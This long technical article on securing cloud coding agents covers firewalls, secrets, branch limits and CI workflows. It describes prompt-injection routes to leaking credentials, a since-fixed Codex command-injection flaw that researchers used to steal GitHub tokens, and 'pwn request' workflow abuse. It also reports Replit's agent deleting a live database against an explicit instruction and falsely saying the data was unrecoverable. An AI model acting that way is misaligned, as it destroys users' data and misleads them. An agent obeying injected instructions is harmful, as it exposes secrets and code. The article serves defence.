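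OpenAI recognises a similar danger for ChatGPT, where very strict allowlists can produce so many false alarms that people learn to click through warnings. Messages in coding agents could have the same effect. Codex's notice about the Python packages named the blocked domains and suggested allowing them, which was good advice in that case. If a hostile script triggered the same kind of notice, a user used to following such advice might add the attacker's site to the allowlist. Copilot's warning includes the command as well as the address, so an administrator is more likely to notice when a request is unrelated to the task.

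When OpenAI's employees run Codex on their own computers, it can reach the sites OpenAI expects it to need and must get approval for unfamiliar ones. A person is often available to approve or refuse these requests. Cloud tasks run unattended, so the team has to make most of these decisions beforehand.

From July 15, 2025, GitHub let customers change the firewall from a repository's settings page, where they could add sites, drop the recommended allowlist or turn the firewall off. An administrator rushing to fix a failing build could therefore remove the protection from a whole repository. In April 2026, GitHub announced that an organisation's administrators could make these choices for all its repositories at once (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). As of August 2026, the default still leaves these choices to each repository's administrators, so an organisation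 that wants one policy has to set it.

An organisation can also stop repositories from adding their own sites to the allowlist. If it doesn't, Copilot combines their entries with the organisation's, which repositories can't delete. A careless entry in the organisation's list therefore opens that site to the agent in every repository.

Cursor gives individuals more freedom. Team administrators can set a default, but users can override it, and as of April 2026 only Enterprise customers can lock the team's choice. Codex users set network access separately for each cloud environment, and PromptArmor advises organisations to require that they leave it off. If a task needs network access, PromptArmor recommends starting with an empty allowlist, adding only sites the team has vetted, and creating a new environment for each kind of work so that one project's exceptions don't apply to others.

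For its upgrade, the shop could limit the agent to the package registry and to read-only methods. The agent could then download version 3 and run the tests, but the script in OpenAI's example would fail. The shop would still be exposed to bad packages, and OpenAI lists malware and vulnerable libraries among the risks of internet access. If an attacker had taken over the maintainers' account and published a tampered version 3, the firewall would let it through because it would come from the approved registry.

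## Passwords, keys and tokens within the agent's reach

Network rules determine which services an agent can contact, but most services that hold anything valuable also require a credential. Suppose the shop's firewall lets the agent reach the database of live orders. The agent will get an error message unless it has the password, which would let it read every order and, if the account has permission, delete them too. A confined agent can affect the outside world only through the code it hands back and whatever its network access and credentials together allow.

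The agent needs a credential to clone a private repository, and usually another to install a company's own packages from a private server. The damage from a stolen credential depends on what it gives access to, what its holder may do there and how long it keeps working.

A machine's network location can also act as a credential, because some internal services trust any computer on the company network. Customers can run Copilot on their own machines to give it access to internal resources, according to GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*. They have to turn off Copilot's firewall, which doesn't work on such machines, and GitHub tells them to set up their own network controls.

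### Which credentials reach the agent

Coding agents usually get credentials through environment variables. A project's tests could read a database password from a variable without anyone writing it into the code, but commands the agent runs can also read it.

Codex lets customers store settings as secrets or as environment variables. It removes secrets before the agent phase, but, as Vaughan explained in May 2026, environment variables stay readable for the whole task. The agent can therefore read a password that a customer has stored as an environment variable by mistake.

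Copies of a secret can remain after it is removed from the settings. If the setup script logs in to a package server by writing the token to a configuration file, that file may still be there when the agent starts. Codex saves the machine's state after setup, so later tasks could begin with the same file. The script can prevent this by deleting the file before setup ends.

Some programs also need a key while they run, and Codex's secrets can't provide it. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user with this problem considered having the setup script copy the secrets into the environment. The user saw that this was equivalent to storing them as environment variables but took more work. A separate key-management system would have worked but seemed too complicated. Someone replied that they never let a secret enter the model's context and instead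 give the agent tools that use the key in ordinary code and return only the result.

Copilot has a dedicated store called "Agents" secrets. According to GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent*, the agent receives nothing from the stores for GitHub's other services, including GitHub Actions. A password that the shop's deployment workflow uses therefore doesn't reach the agent unless somebody also adds it to the Agents store.

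Unlike Codex, Copilot keeps these secrets available during both setup and the task. GitHub masks their values in the session log, which protects them from people who read the log but not from a program that sends them elsewhere. Secrets whose names begin with COPILOT_MCP_ go only to MCP servers, so the agent can use an external tool that needs a key without having the key in its own environment.

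Until May 8, 2026, administrators had to enter Copilot's secrets separately for each repository. GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that an organisation could now share one secret across any or all of its repositories. This saves work, but an injected instruction in any of those repositories could expose the shared secret. An owner can avoid much of this risk by sharing the secret only with repositories that need it.

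Copilot also gets a GitHub token for its own work. By default, the token works only in the repository where the agent is running, and GitHub revokes it when the session ends. An attacker who obtains the token can use it only until then, so a token found in an old log is useless.

Cursor's *Secrets & Network* describes three classes of secret. The agent can see ordinary environment variables. Runtime secrets are also environment variables, but Cursor replaces their values with "[REDACTED]" in command results, the chat transcript and commits. Build secrets are available only while Cursor builds the machine's image from a customer's Dockerfile, a list of installation instructions.

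Redaction works well against accidents, such as a test that prints a password in an error message. It is weaker against an injected instruction, because a command can send a runtime secret to a website without displaying it to the model.

| Product and setting, 2026 | During setup | While the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| Codex secret | Readable | Removed |
| Codex environment variable | Readable | Readable |
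| Copilot Agents secret | Readable | Readable, but masked in logs |
| Copilot secret for MCP servers | MCP servers only | MCP servers only |
| Cursor environment variable | Readable | Readable |
| Cursor runtime secret | Readable | Readable by programs, but hidden from the model |
| Cursor build secret | Image build only | Absent |

Cursor recommends using short-lived identity tokens instead of stored keys to access cloud services. The agent's machine requests a token signed by Cursor, and a provider such as Amazon checks the signature before granting access. An agent influenced by an attacker could still request a token during the task, but a stolen token soon expires.

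Short key lifetimes also reduce the risk from saved copies of the machine's disk. Cursor keeps these copies, encrypted, until they have gone unused for 30 days, and customers can't delete them on demand. If a script writes a long-lived key to the disk, the key may therefore still be stored and valid weeks after the task ends. Revoking the key is the surest remedy.

### Installing packages while the keys are present

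Codex keeps secrets from the model by separating setup from the agent's work, but the secrets are still on the machine during setup, when the most unfamiliar code arrives. The setup script has the secrets and network access while it installs a long list of packages. Code that a package runs during installation can usually read whatever the script can, so a hostile package could copy the secrets and send them out before the model reads any files.

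Attackers already use this method against ordinary developers, and it does not require an AI agent. In September 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of a worm called Shai-Hulud that had compromised more than 500 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript libraries. The worm searched each infected machine for credentials and uploaded those it found to public GitHub repositories. It also used stolen npm credentials to publish infected versions of the victims' packages.

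A team can reduce the risk by recording the exact version of every package and refusing to install anything else. Vaughan's example maintenance script does this with a package manager's "frozen lockfile" option. This protects well against a tampered version that appears overnight, but less well during an upgrade, when the task is to install a version the team hasn't used before.

Narrower credentials help in that case. If the token for the shop's private packages can only download them, a thief can read the shop's code but can't publish a tampered package under its name. Cursor's example for build secrets makes the token available only to the installation step that needs it, so programs in other steps can't read it. GitHub's sample setup file for Copilot gives the setup job permission only to read the repository, and the agent later receives its own token.

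If one of Copilot's setup steps fails, Copilot skips the rest and starts work with the machine as it is. If a team waits until the last step to delete a token file, the file may still be there when Copilot starts work, so it is safer to delete it in the step that creates it.

### The Codex flaw that exposed GitHub tokens

Phantom Labs, the research arm of the security company BeyondTrust, found a critical flaw in Codex's setup stage. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by the time SiliconANGLE reported the findings on March 30, 2026, in *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds*.

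When Codex prepared a container, it passed the branch's name to a command shell, the program that runs typed commands, without properly checking it. Anyone who could choose the name could make the shell run their own commands. This old kind of software flaw, called command injection, resembles prompt injection but can be prevented much more reliably, because software can reject suspicious names and mark the rest so that the shell treats them purely as data.

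The researchers exploited the flaw to obtain the GitHub OAuth token that Codex used to access the repository. An OAuth token lets one service act on a user's account at another without knowing the password. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* reports that the tokens gave access to repositories, workflows and private code. If a company had granted Codex broad permissions, a thief could have gone well beyond the repository named in the task.

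The token expired quickly, so the researchers automated the attack to use it before then. They also showed that someone with access to a shared repository could give a branch a malicious name, disguised to look ordinary on screen, and collect the tokens of colleagues who used Codex with that branch.

Neither the disposable machine nor the offline agent phase would have stopped this attack. The commands ran inside the container, where the token already was, so the attacker did not need to escape. The commands also ran during setup, while the machine still had network access. Even when the machine is offline, the task's output reaches the user, and the researchers could make the token appear there.

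According to Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens*, BeyondTrust reported the flaw on December 16, 2025, and OpenAI released a first fix on December 23. By January 30, 2026, OpenAI had strengthened shell command protections and restricted what the tokens could do. It also shortened the tokens' lifetimes. The checks on branch names closed this route, and the token restrictions should limit the damage if someone finds another.

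The researchers found a related weakness in the Codex programs that run on a developer's own computer. These programs stored login data in a file, and anyone who had already broken into the computer could use that data to reach the developer's GitHub repositories through OpenAI's service. Cloud tasks don't expose that file, but a developer who uses both versions of Codex has to protect two sets of credentials.

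### Keeping the real key outside

An attacker can still steal a short-lived token, so a stronger design keeps the real key out of the agent's machine. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, guidance for developers who build their own agents on its platform, recommends sending requests through a credential broker where possible. The broker runs outside the machine and adds the key to approved requests as they leave. OpenAI warns that fetching a key from a secure store and placing it in the environment doesn't give the same protection, because the agent's code can read it there.

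For example, the shop's agent might need to test a program that orders shipping labels from a parcel company. The program sends its request with a placeholder instead of the real key. The broker checks that the request is going to the parcel company, replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request. The agent receives the label but never sees the key. If an injected instruction makes the agent send its credentials to an attacker, the attacker gets only the placeholder.

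OpenAI's "vault credentials" similarly keep the real values outside the agent environments it hosts. A developer who supplies their own machine must still leave one key on it, which the machine uses to connect to OpenAI. That key permits nothing else, so a thief couldn't use it to run up model charges.

GitHub also keeps keys away from the agent in Agentic Workflows. The agent needs a key to call a language model, so GitHub stores the key in a separate proxy and routes the model's traffic through it. Another component holds the keys for external tools. GitHub describes a trade-off between security and usefulness, because coding also requires compilers, scripts and other files already on the machine. It therefore lets the agent read the machine's file system but covers selected folders with empty ones.

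*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that brokers any key a program sends in the header of a web request, the part that holds information about the request. Each agent runs in a small virtual machine with no network card, and its requests can leave only through a proxy on the host computer. The proxy ties each key to exact host names and one header field. If a key's placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request. It also deletes the key from any reply that repeats it.

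Box also guards against forgotten copies of credentials. It doesn't copy common types of credential files into the machine, and it won't start if any project file contains the value of a key it is protecting.

On October 26, 2026, the system passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks on real virtual machines. In one, a test server received the real key while the agent's machine held only the placeholder. In another, the proxy blocked the same placeholder because it was in the wrong field. Ghosh also ran automated tests that bombard a program with malformed data, and they found nine problems, all since fixed. The most serious could have let an oddly formed request carry a real key to another site while Box's records listed only the approved one.

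That flaw shows a drawback of the design. A broker holds every key in one place and reads messages from a machine that may be hostile, so its own code has to be very good. The evidence for Box is still thin on this point, because all the end-to-end attacks were scripted and nobody had yet put a capable agent in a box and told it to get out. Ghosh also hadn't measured how much the system slows down ordinary work. The first version lacks an extra layer of confinement around the virtual machine software, which Ghosh calls the most important missing defence.

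A more basic limit is that Box, like an allowlist, doesn't evaluate what a request contains. If the shop's GitHub token has permission to delete a repository, the agent can send a deletion request and the proxy will add the real token to it. Preventing such misuse requires narrower permissions on the token, since a broker only prevents its theft.

### Agents with access to live data

The best-known example of such misuse involved neither theft nor an attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the SaaStr community for software companies, was building an application with the AI agent of Replit, an online programming service. Lemkin reported on X that the agent had deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes without permission. The agent also told him that the data couldn't be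 restored, but he recovered it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production databases and announced a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes without making any.

Replit's agent also ran on the provider's computers, so running remotely was not enough to protect the data. The agent wasn't confined the way Codex cloud and Copilot normally are. Its commands acted directly on live data, and the only safeguard for the database was an instruction in ordinary language. Reviewing a pull request afterwards wouldn't have helped, because the records were in a database, not the repository. A credential broker wouldn't have helped either, because it would have supplied the correct password for the deletion.

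Withholding production access would have prevented the data loss. If the shop gives its agent a test database filled with invented orders, the same mistaken command destroys nothing anyone needs. By default, neither Codex nor Copilot has a production password, but a hurried developer can give it one by pasting the live password into Codex's environment variables or Copilot's Agents secrets to make a failing test pass.

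Withholding credentials from the agent, like running it on a disposable machine, protects only until someone merges the agent's code. Many projects contain migrations, which are scripts that change the structure of a database when a new version goes live. An agent with no password can write a migration that deletes a column of customer addresses. The migration is harmless on the branch, but after the merge the deployment workflow may run it with the production password.

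## Restricting the agent to one branch

An agent with no production passwords could still change the shop's live software by pushing to main, because the deployment workflow releases whatever arrives there. The agent has to write to the repository to deliver its work, and a credential that can write to one branch can often write to all of them. Either the provider or the code host therefore has to enforce a separate rule that stops the agent from pushing to main.

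### From an edit to the shared repository

The agent edits and commits files on its temporary machine. Its commits do not affect the code host until it pushes them, even if the agent made them on the machine's copy of main.

A push sends new commits to the host, along with a request to move a branch's name to the newest one. The host first checks the credential and refuses the push if the holder can't write to the repository. It then applies the branch's rules, which might require that changes to main go through a pull request or that every commit be signed. If the push breaks a rule, the host returns an error and leaves the branch unchanged.

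The provider can check the agent's work before the host does. Cursor, for example, scans commit messages and files for secrets that the customer has marked for redaction, and rejects a commit that contains one. Unlike the host's check, which covers every push, a provider's check misses any push made outside the provider's software, such as one from a thief with a stolen token.

### Copilot's single branch

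Copilot can't run "git push" or other Git commands directly, according to GitHub's April 2026 account of the agent's risks and mitigations. Its credentials allow only what GitHub calls simple push operations. GitHub doesn't define the term, but it probably excludes force pushes, which replace a branch's history instead of adding to it.

For most tasks, GitHub creates a new branch whose name begins with "copilot/", and the agent can push only to that branch. If someone mentions @copilot on an existing pull request, the agent can push to that pull request's branch instead. For example, if a developer at the shop has started the library upgrade by hand and asks @copilot in its pull request to fix the failing test, the agent's commit goes onto the developer's branch.

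Mentioning @copilot on a pull request used to make Copilot open a second pull request on top of the first, so the developer could reject the agent's fix without touching the original work. GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026) announced in March that Copilot now pushes to the existing pull request by default, though users can still ask for a separate one. The new default avoids a second merge but mixes the agent's commits with a colleague's. It doesn't work on pull requests from forks, the separate copies of a repository in which outside contributors usually work. Microsoft's training page still describes the older limit, under which Copilot could push only to copilot/ branches.

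An existing branch may also be more important than one made for a single task. Some teams keep a permanent branch called staging, deploy it to a test server, and open a pull request from it into main before each release. As GitHub describes the rule, mentioning Copilot on that pull request would let it push to staging. These teams should protect staging as well as main.

Copilot opens its pull requests as drafts, which GitHub won't merge until someone marks them ready for review. The agent can't mark its own pull request ready, approve it or merge it. In November 2026, GitHub was still telling enterprise customers that Copilot couldn't push to a default branch or merge pull requests. If the agent followed an injected instruction to merge its work at once, the attempt would fail.

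The limit controls only which branch Copilot writes to. On that branch, the agent can edit the instructions that later agents will read. It can also change files that an administrator has told Copilot to ignore, because the cloud agent doesn't follow those exclusions, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. For files that configure Copilot and its external tools, GitHub recommends assigning them to a team in a CODEOWNERS file and requiring that team to approve any edit.

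Copilot also has to follow the repository's own rules, as a human developer would. Administrators can group these rules into rulesets, each of which can cover many branches or repositories. Copilot can't satisfy some rules. For example, a rule that accepts commits only from certain authors can stop it from creating or updating pull requests. An administrator can exempt Copilot by adding it to the ruleset as a "bypass actor". The exemption applies to the whole ruleset, so it is safer to put the author rule in its own ruleset and keep Copilot subject to the other rules.

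### Agents that connect through an app

Codex, Jules and Cursor are third-party services that connect to GitHub through a GitHub App. The app gives the service its own identity on GitHub and a set of permissions, which the repository's owner accepts when installing it. To push code, an app needs write permission for the repository's contents. That permission covers every branch, and GitHub doesn't offer it for a single branch. The agent stays on its own branch only if the provider's software keeps it there or the repository's rules block its pushes to other branches.

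| Product | As of | How work reaches GitHub | Branch limit the provider states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | November 2026 | Through GitHub's own restricted push | One branch per task, never the default branch |
| Codex cloud | August 2026 | Through the ChatGPT GitHub Connector | None beyond the repository's own rules |
| Jules | July 2026 | Through the Google Labs Jules app | None |
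| Cursor cloud agents | April 2026 | Through Cursor's app, with read-write permission | None |

The person who starts the task may have fewer rights than the app. GitHub issues apps two kinds of token: user access tokens, which permit only what both the app and the user may do, and installation tokens, which depend on the app's permissions alone. If a trainee who can only read the shop's repository starts a task through a service that uses an installation token, GitHub won't stop the service from writing to it, so the provider has to check the trainee's rights itself.

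Codex uses short-lived installation tokens and honours existing GitHub permissions and branch protection, according to a guide for developers at Chico State, a university in California. GitHub enforces the branch protection, but an installation token doesn't reflect users' permissions, so OpenAI must be checking those itself. OpenAI's *Admin Setup* says that anyone with access to the repository can push pull requests from their own Codex tasks, but it contains no rule that confines Codex to one branch. This seldom matters in normal use, because the user sees the diff before opening a pull request, but a company that wants a guarantee should protect main.

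From February 2026, Jules could push follow-up work without anyone pressing a button. Google's *Auto-Fixing CI Failures and configure Jules to commit as you* (2026) describes how, when an automated check failed on a pull request Jules had created, the agent worked out a fix, committed it and resubmitted the pull request. Neither that announcement nor Google's FAQ mentions anything that prevents Jules from pushing elsewhere in the repository.

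Cursor asks for read-write access to each repository its agents will edit. In the forum thread *Cursor GitHub App Does Not Have Issue View or Create Permissions*, Cursor explains that the app requests broad permissions but the token on the agent's machine has fewer. In another thread, *Cloud Agent gh/git token missing issues:write*, a user tested that token from inside the machine and pushed a new branch. The same token should also be able to push to an unprotected main branch.

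Providers can narrow a token to particular repositories and permissions, as GitHub advises. This protects the customer's other repositories, but it doesn't separate the agent's branch from main within a repository.

### Deleting a folder on three kinds of branch

Suppose the agent finds a folder of shipping-label templates during the library upgrade. None of the tests use the folder, and it contains dates in the old format, so the agent concludes that it is left over from version 2 and deletes it. The tests still pass, and the agent commits and pushes the deletion.

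If the push goes to the agent's own branch, the host accepts it and main keeps the folder. By default, workflows don't run on Copilot's new code until someone approves them, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. The pull request lists every template as a deleted file. A reviewer who notices can ask the agent to restore the folder, or a developer can copy it from main into the branch with one Git command and keep the rest of the upgrade. The team can also close the pull request and delete the branch.

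Undoing the change takes slightly more care if the agent was working on a colleague's branch, because deleting the branch would also discard the colleague's work. Someone has to reverse the agent's commit instead. If the colleague has already downloaded that commit, the folder will have disappeared from their computer too, and it will return when they download the correction.

If the agent tries to push the deletion straight to main, and a rule requires all changes to main to go through a pull request, the host refuses the push. The commit stays on the temporary machine, so the team has nothing to undo. The agent receives an error but can still push its work to another branch, where a reviewer would see the deletion.

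Some teams protect main only against force pushes and branch deletion. Neither rule would stop the agent from pushing a commit that removes a folder, because the commit adds to the branch's history without rewriting it. The host would also accept the push if an administrator had put the agent's app on the ruleset's bypass list.

If main is unprotected, the push succeeds immediately. Everyone who then updates their copy of the project loses the folder from their working files, and the deployment workflow may release the software without it. A developer can restore the templates exactly as they were with a revert, which is a new commit that reverses the changes in an earlier one. The revert doesn't affect work that colleagues have committed since, unless that work touches the same files, in which case somebody may have to resolve a conflict.

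A force push to an unprotected main is harder to repair. If the agent replaced the branch's recent history, the lost commits would no longer be part of main, and a developer could not restore them with a revert. The commits often survive on a colleague's computer, and the host may keep them for a while, but someone has to find them and push them again. A rule against force pushes is therefore worth having even in a small project whose developers are allowed to push to main.

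Disconnecting the agent doesn't undo anything it has already pushed. Mistral, a French AI company, has its own cloud coding agent. Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions* states that branches, commits and pull requests stay on GitHub after a customer revokes the agent's access. The shop would have to remove the agent's access to prevent another bad push and then revert the first one separately.

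### Code comes back, but its effects may not

Git can restore the templates because earlier commits still contain them. But a revert can't undo what the program did while they were missing, just as it can't recall invoices that have already been sent. Parcels that missed a collection because they had no labels will still arrive late.

Stored data can be lost for good. If a merged migration deletes the column of customer addresses from the live database, reverting the commit removes the migration script from the project but doesn't restore the addresses, because the repository never contained them. The shop would need a database backup, and even then it could lose any addresses entered after the backup was made.

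If the agent commits confidential data, such as a password or key, the data stays in the Git history. A revert or other later commit can remove it from the current files, but anyone with the full history can still read it in the earlier commit.

The harm from a bad change on main depends on how quickly the software goes live and what it does before someone notices. A team that deploys once a week, after a person has checked the release, has several days in which a revert undoes the whole mistake, while a team that deploys on every push may have only a few minutes.

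### Signatures and co-authors

When a bad change gets through, the team needs to know where it came from. Git's author field is weak evidence on its own, because anyone can set the author of a commit on their own computer to almost any text, as a developer points out in *Attributing a commit to a different author*, a discussion among programmers of the LLVM compiler.

A digital signature is much harder to fake. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from the commit's contents, and the host checks it with the matching public key. If anyone alters the commit afterwards, the signature no longer matches. GitHub labels commits that pass this check "Verified".

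Copilot's cloud agent began signing its commits in spring 2026. Before then, it couldn't be used in repositories that required signed commits, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*. Cursor also signs its agents' commits, using a key protected by dedicated security hardware, and both GitHub and GitLab mark them as verified.

The Verified badge shows that a commit came from the agent and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show whether the code is correct or safe. GitHub marks the commit as Verified when Copilot deletes the shop's label templates by mistake, and it would do the same if a hostile issue had told the agent to add a back door. A rule that requires signatures therefore blocks commits from anyone impersonating the agent, but doesn't block the agent's own mistakes.

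The signature also doesn't identify the person who started the agent. Copilot's commits name the agent as author and that person as co-author. GitHub's *Commit together with co-authors* explains that a co-author record is a line of text at the end of the commit message, so anybody can type one. Copilot's co-author line is more reliable because the signature covers the message as well as the code, so replacing the name afterwards would invalidate the signature.

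When a team requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a change can't supply the required approval. GitHub needs the requester's identity to apply this rule.

By default, Google's Jules was the only author of its commits, but from February 2026 users could share the credit or make themselves the sole author. The setting applied to every repository and every kind of task, including scheduled ones that ran without the user present. Google said users wanted their GitHub activity charts to reflect work they had initiated. But when the user is the sole author, the author field doesn't show colleagues that an AI system wrote the change. These commits will stay in their repositories after Jules closes, and a team that later discovers a fault in the agent's work will have trouble finding them all.

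### Agents that edit issues

Branch protection covers only changes to a branch. Agents can also label, assign or close issues, which changes records on the code host without creating a commit. If an agent wrongly closes a customer's bug report, the team may stop looking for the fault. Someone can reopen the issue once they notice the mistake.

In July 2026, GitHub began letting automations suggest such changes instead of making them. A suggestion stays on the issue until someone accepts or declines it. The agent gives a reason for each action and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. GitHub applies high-confidence changes automatically and holds the others for review, though repository administrators can change the threshold.

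This resembles a pull request, but GitHub warns that the approvals are "a workflow convenience, not a security control". The host doesn't enforce them, so an agent with permission to change issues can apply a change directly instead of suggesting it. Copilot, by contrast, can't push to main. The confidence ratings don't stop an attacker either, because the agent assigns them itself. A hostile issue that gets an agent to close other people's reports could also get it to rate the decision as high-confidence.

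Some changes to issues can start another agent. GitHub Agentic Workflows can assign an issue to another agent, which may start a new coding task, and adding a label was enough to start Jules. An injected instruction that reaches an issue-sorting agent could therefore start a more capable one.

The reliable way to prevent unwanted changes to issues is to withhold permission to write them. In the forum test of Cursor's token, the push succeeded, but GitHub refused the agent's request to create an issue because the token lacked that permission. The user reported this as a fault because the app's settings showed the permission as granted. As a workaround, a Cursor reply in *Cursor GH app doesn't seem to have the correct permissions* recommends that the user create a personal access token that can write issues and pull requests, and add it to the agent's environment.

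With that token, the agent acts on GitHub as the user. It can close issues, and it may be able to approve its own work because permission to write pull requests also covers reviews. A developer who only wants the agent to file bug reports can leave out the pull-request permission and limit the token to one repository.

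## Automated workflows that run on the agent's branch

An agent's code can run even if it is never merged into main. Many teams want new code tested before anyone reviews it, so a push or a new pull request can start workflows within seconds. These workflows run on separate machines, which may hold passwords the agent never received and have access to services the agent couldn't reach. Unmerged code can therefore leak a secret or change a database, and closing the pull request afterwards won't undo either.

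### The library upgrade on a second machine

The shop defines each workflow in a text file in the repository's .github/workflows folder. The test workflow starts when someone opens or updates a pull request. GitHub provides a fresh machine, which copies the proposed code, installs the libraries that code lists and runs the shop's test script.

After the agent's upgrade, that machine installs version 3 of the date library instead of version 2. If an attacker has tampered with version 3, its installation program runs on a machine that holds the workflow's secrets, such as a key for the parcel company's test service. Copilot's separate store of secrets kept such keys off the agent's machine, but the workflow runs the agent's code on a machine that has them, where Copilot's firewall doesn't apply.

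A well-intentioned edit to the test script can also do harm. The agent might add a command that empties the orders table before each test, so that old invoices don't affect the result. On the agent's machine, this clears a database of invented orders, but if the workflow connects to a database that the shop's developers share, the command deletes their test data.

A change to a workflow file can do more, because the file determines when the job starts, which secrets it requests and what its token may do. GitHub (2026) explained in June that the version in the triggering commit is ordinarily the one that runs. The shop's deployment workflow has a line restricting it to pushes to main. An agent trying to check whether version 3 deploys properly could delete that line on its branch, and its next push could release the unreviewed code to customers. The push wouldn't break any branch rule, because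 main would be unchanged.

Reviewers may not recognise all the code that will run. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, a guide to one kind of workflow, warns that configuration files and dependencies can also execute code, even without an obvious build step.

### Approving Copilot's workflow runs

GitHub's main safeguard is to hold workflow runs on Copilot's code until a person approves them. The idea comes from open-source projects, where GitHub (2021) began requiring someone with write access to approve runs for first-time contributors. GitHub now treats Copilot like an outside contributor too. As of September 2026, when Copilot pushed to a pull request, workflows did not run by default until someone clicked "Approve and run workflows" on the pull request's page.

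GitHub tells the approver to read the proposed changes before allowing workflows to run, especially any changes in the workflows folder. The approver is deciding whether the code is safe to run, which is a separate decision from whether to merge it. For example, an upgrade that prints the wrong dates is safe to test if the tests use invented orders, but even a correct upgrade is unsafe to run if its test script also downloads a program from an unfamiliar address.

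Waiting for approval slows the work down. Copilot can run many tests on its own machine, but those that need the parcel company's key have to run in the workflow, which waits for approval. If one fails and Copilot pushes a correction, the new run has to wait for approval too. On March 13, 2026, GitHub began letting repository administrators skip the approval, though it remained the default. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explained that the hold delays feedback on whether Copilot's code passes its tests, and that some teams may prefer speed despite the risks.

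In its instructions for this setting, GitHub warns that unreviewed code written by Copilot may gain write access to the repository or reach the secrets stored for GitHub Actions. Copilot's own credentials can't push to main, but a workflow's token can have broader permissions, so code that Copilot wrote might use that token to push to an unprotected main branch.

Carelessly approving a workflow can also expose much more on Copilot's pull request than on an outside contributor's. An outside contributor usually works in a fork, and GitHub gives a fork's ordinary pull-request workflow a read-only token and withholds other secrets, even after approval. Copilot's branch is in the repository itself, so an approved workflow there can receive both secrets and a more powerful token.

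In August, GitHub (2026) announced that it would relaunch the cloud agent no earlier than September 28 as part of a single Copilot product. GitHub mentioned no change to workflow approvals there, but administrators should check the approval setting after the relaunch.

### Agents and services outside the hold

GitHub applies the same hold to some other automated contributors. In June 2026 it extended workflow approval to pull requests from github-actions[bot], the account that workflows use to open pull requests. Before that, these pull requests couldn't run workflows, so people could accidentally merge them without tests, according to GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026). Coding agents from other companies also get Copilot's protections when users start them through GitHub, as GitHub's *About third-party coding agents* explains. Support for these agents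 is in public preview.

This protection depends on where the task starts. Codex cloud, Jules and Cursor can also push through their own apps, and neither GitHub nor these providers advertise an equivalent hold for those pushes. As of June 2026, everyone with write access to a repository could trigger its workflows by default, so a push from one of these apps is likely to start them immediately. Jules's automatic repairs rely on this quick feedback, while Codex users can normally check the diff first.

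GitHub's workflow execution protections, generally available since September 17, 2026, let administrators specify who may trigger workflows and which events may start them. GitHub checks these rules before a run begins. The rules can cover individual people, GitHub Apps and Copilot, so a team could let an agent's app push code without letting it start workflows. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) reports that rules can also target a single file, so a company could reserve the deployment workflow for a few people and let every contributor run the tests.

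Since July 2026, GitHub has also held workflow runs it finds suspicious, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026). This covers only public repositories, and GitHub might miss an ordinary-looking edit that empties the wrong database.

Preview deployments can bypass all these controls. A preview deployment is a temporary copy of a website, built from an unmerged branch so that reviewers can try it in a browser. Hosting services such as Vercel and Netlify can build one automatically for a new branch or pull request. They connect to the repository through their own apps and build the site on their own machines, so a preview may be running while GitHub's workflows are still waiting for approval.

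A preview of the shop would let a reviewer place an order at nine in the evening and check the date on the invoice. But the build would run the agent's code with whatever settings the hosting service supplies. If these include the live database password, the reviewer's test order becomes a real order, and an unfinished migration could damage paying customers' records. The shop should give previews a separate database and separate keys, and may want to require a login, since a preview can reveal unreleased work to anyone who finds its address. If the hosting service can't withhold secrets from new branches, the shop can turn off automatic previews for agents' branches.

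### Triggers and the workflow's token

The event that starts a workflow determines which version of the workflow file GitHub uses and how much access the run gets. GitHub gives each job a temporary token, GITHUB_TOKEN, to access the repository. A job that only runs tests needs read access to the code, while one that publishes a release may need write access.

| Trigger | Workflow file comes from | Token and secrets |
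|---|---|---|
| push | The pushed commit | Secrets available, and the token may be able to write |
| pull_request from a fork | The pull request's merge commit | Read-only token, no other secrets |
| pull_request from a branch in the same repository | The pull request's merge commit | Secrets available, and the token may be able to write |
| pull_request_target | The default branch | Secrets available, and the token may be able to write |

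A merge commit here is a trial merge of the agent's branch into the target branch. It includes the agent's edits to workflow files, even though nobody has merged the pull request.

People can easily overlook the push trigger because they associate it with trusted colleagues. Apache's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions* warns the foundation's open-source projects that workflows triggered by a push still need care, because they can run with elevated permissions and expose secrets. This warning matters more with a cloud agent, which can push code containing an outsider's instructions.

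The pull_request_target trigger exists for jobs such as labelling contributions from forks. It is safe as long as the job runs only code from the default branch and treats the contribution as data. Some developers run the contributor's code anyway, often because their tests need a password that GitHub withholds from forks. A stranger's code can then use the repository's secrets. Security researchers call this a "pwn request", and GitHub attributes several attacks on software suppliers to it.

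GitHub has tried to make this mistake harder to make. In June, GitHub (2026) released a new version of its standard checkout step, which copies code to the workflow's machine. The new version blocks the common unsafe patterns, and GitHub scheduled the same protection for older supported versions from July 16. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced a broader restriction for public repositories, where the `pull_request_target` trigger would stop working unless an applicable policy explicitly allowed it. Private repositories keep the old default. GitHub had postponed the restriction by a month and planned two two-hour trials in November.

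The new check on the checkout step looks only for code from forks, so it doesn't cover a cloud agent's usual branch. Other triggers can create the same danger, including one that responds to comments and one that starts after another workflow finishes. The danger in each case is that a job that holds secrets may run code nobody has reviewed. A team can often split such a job into one that tests the code without secrets and one that uses the secrets without running the code.

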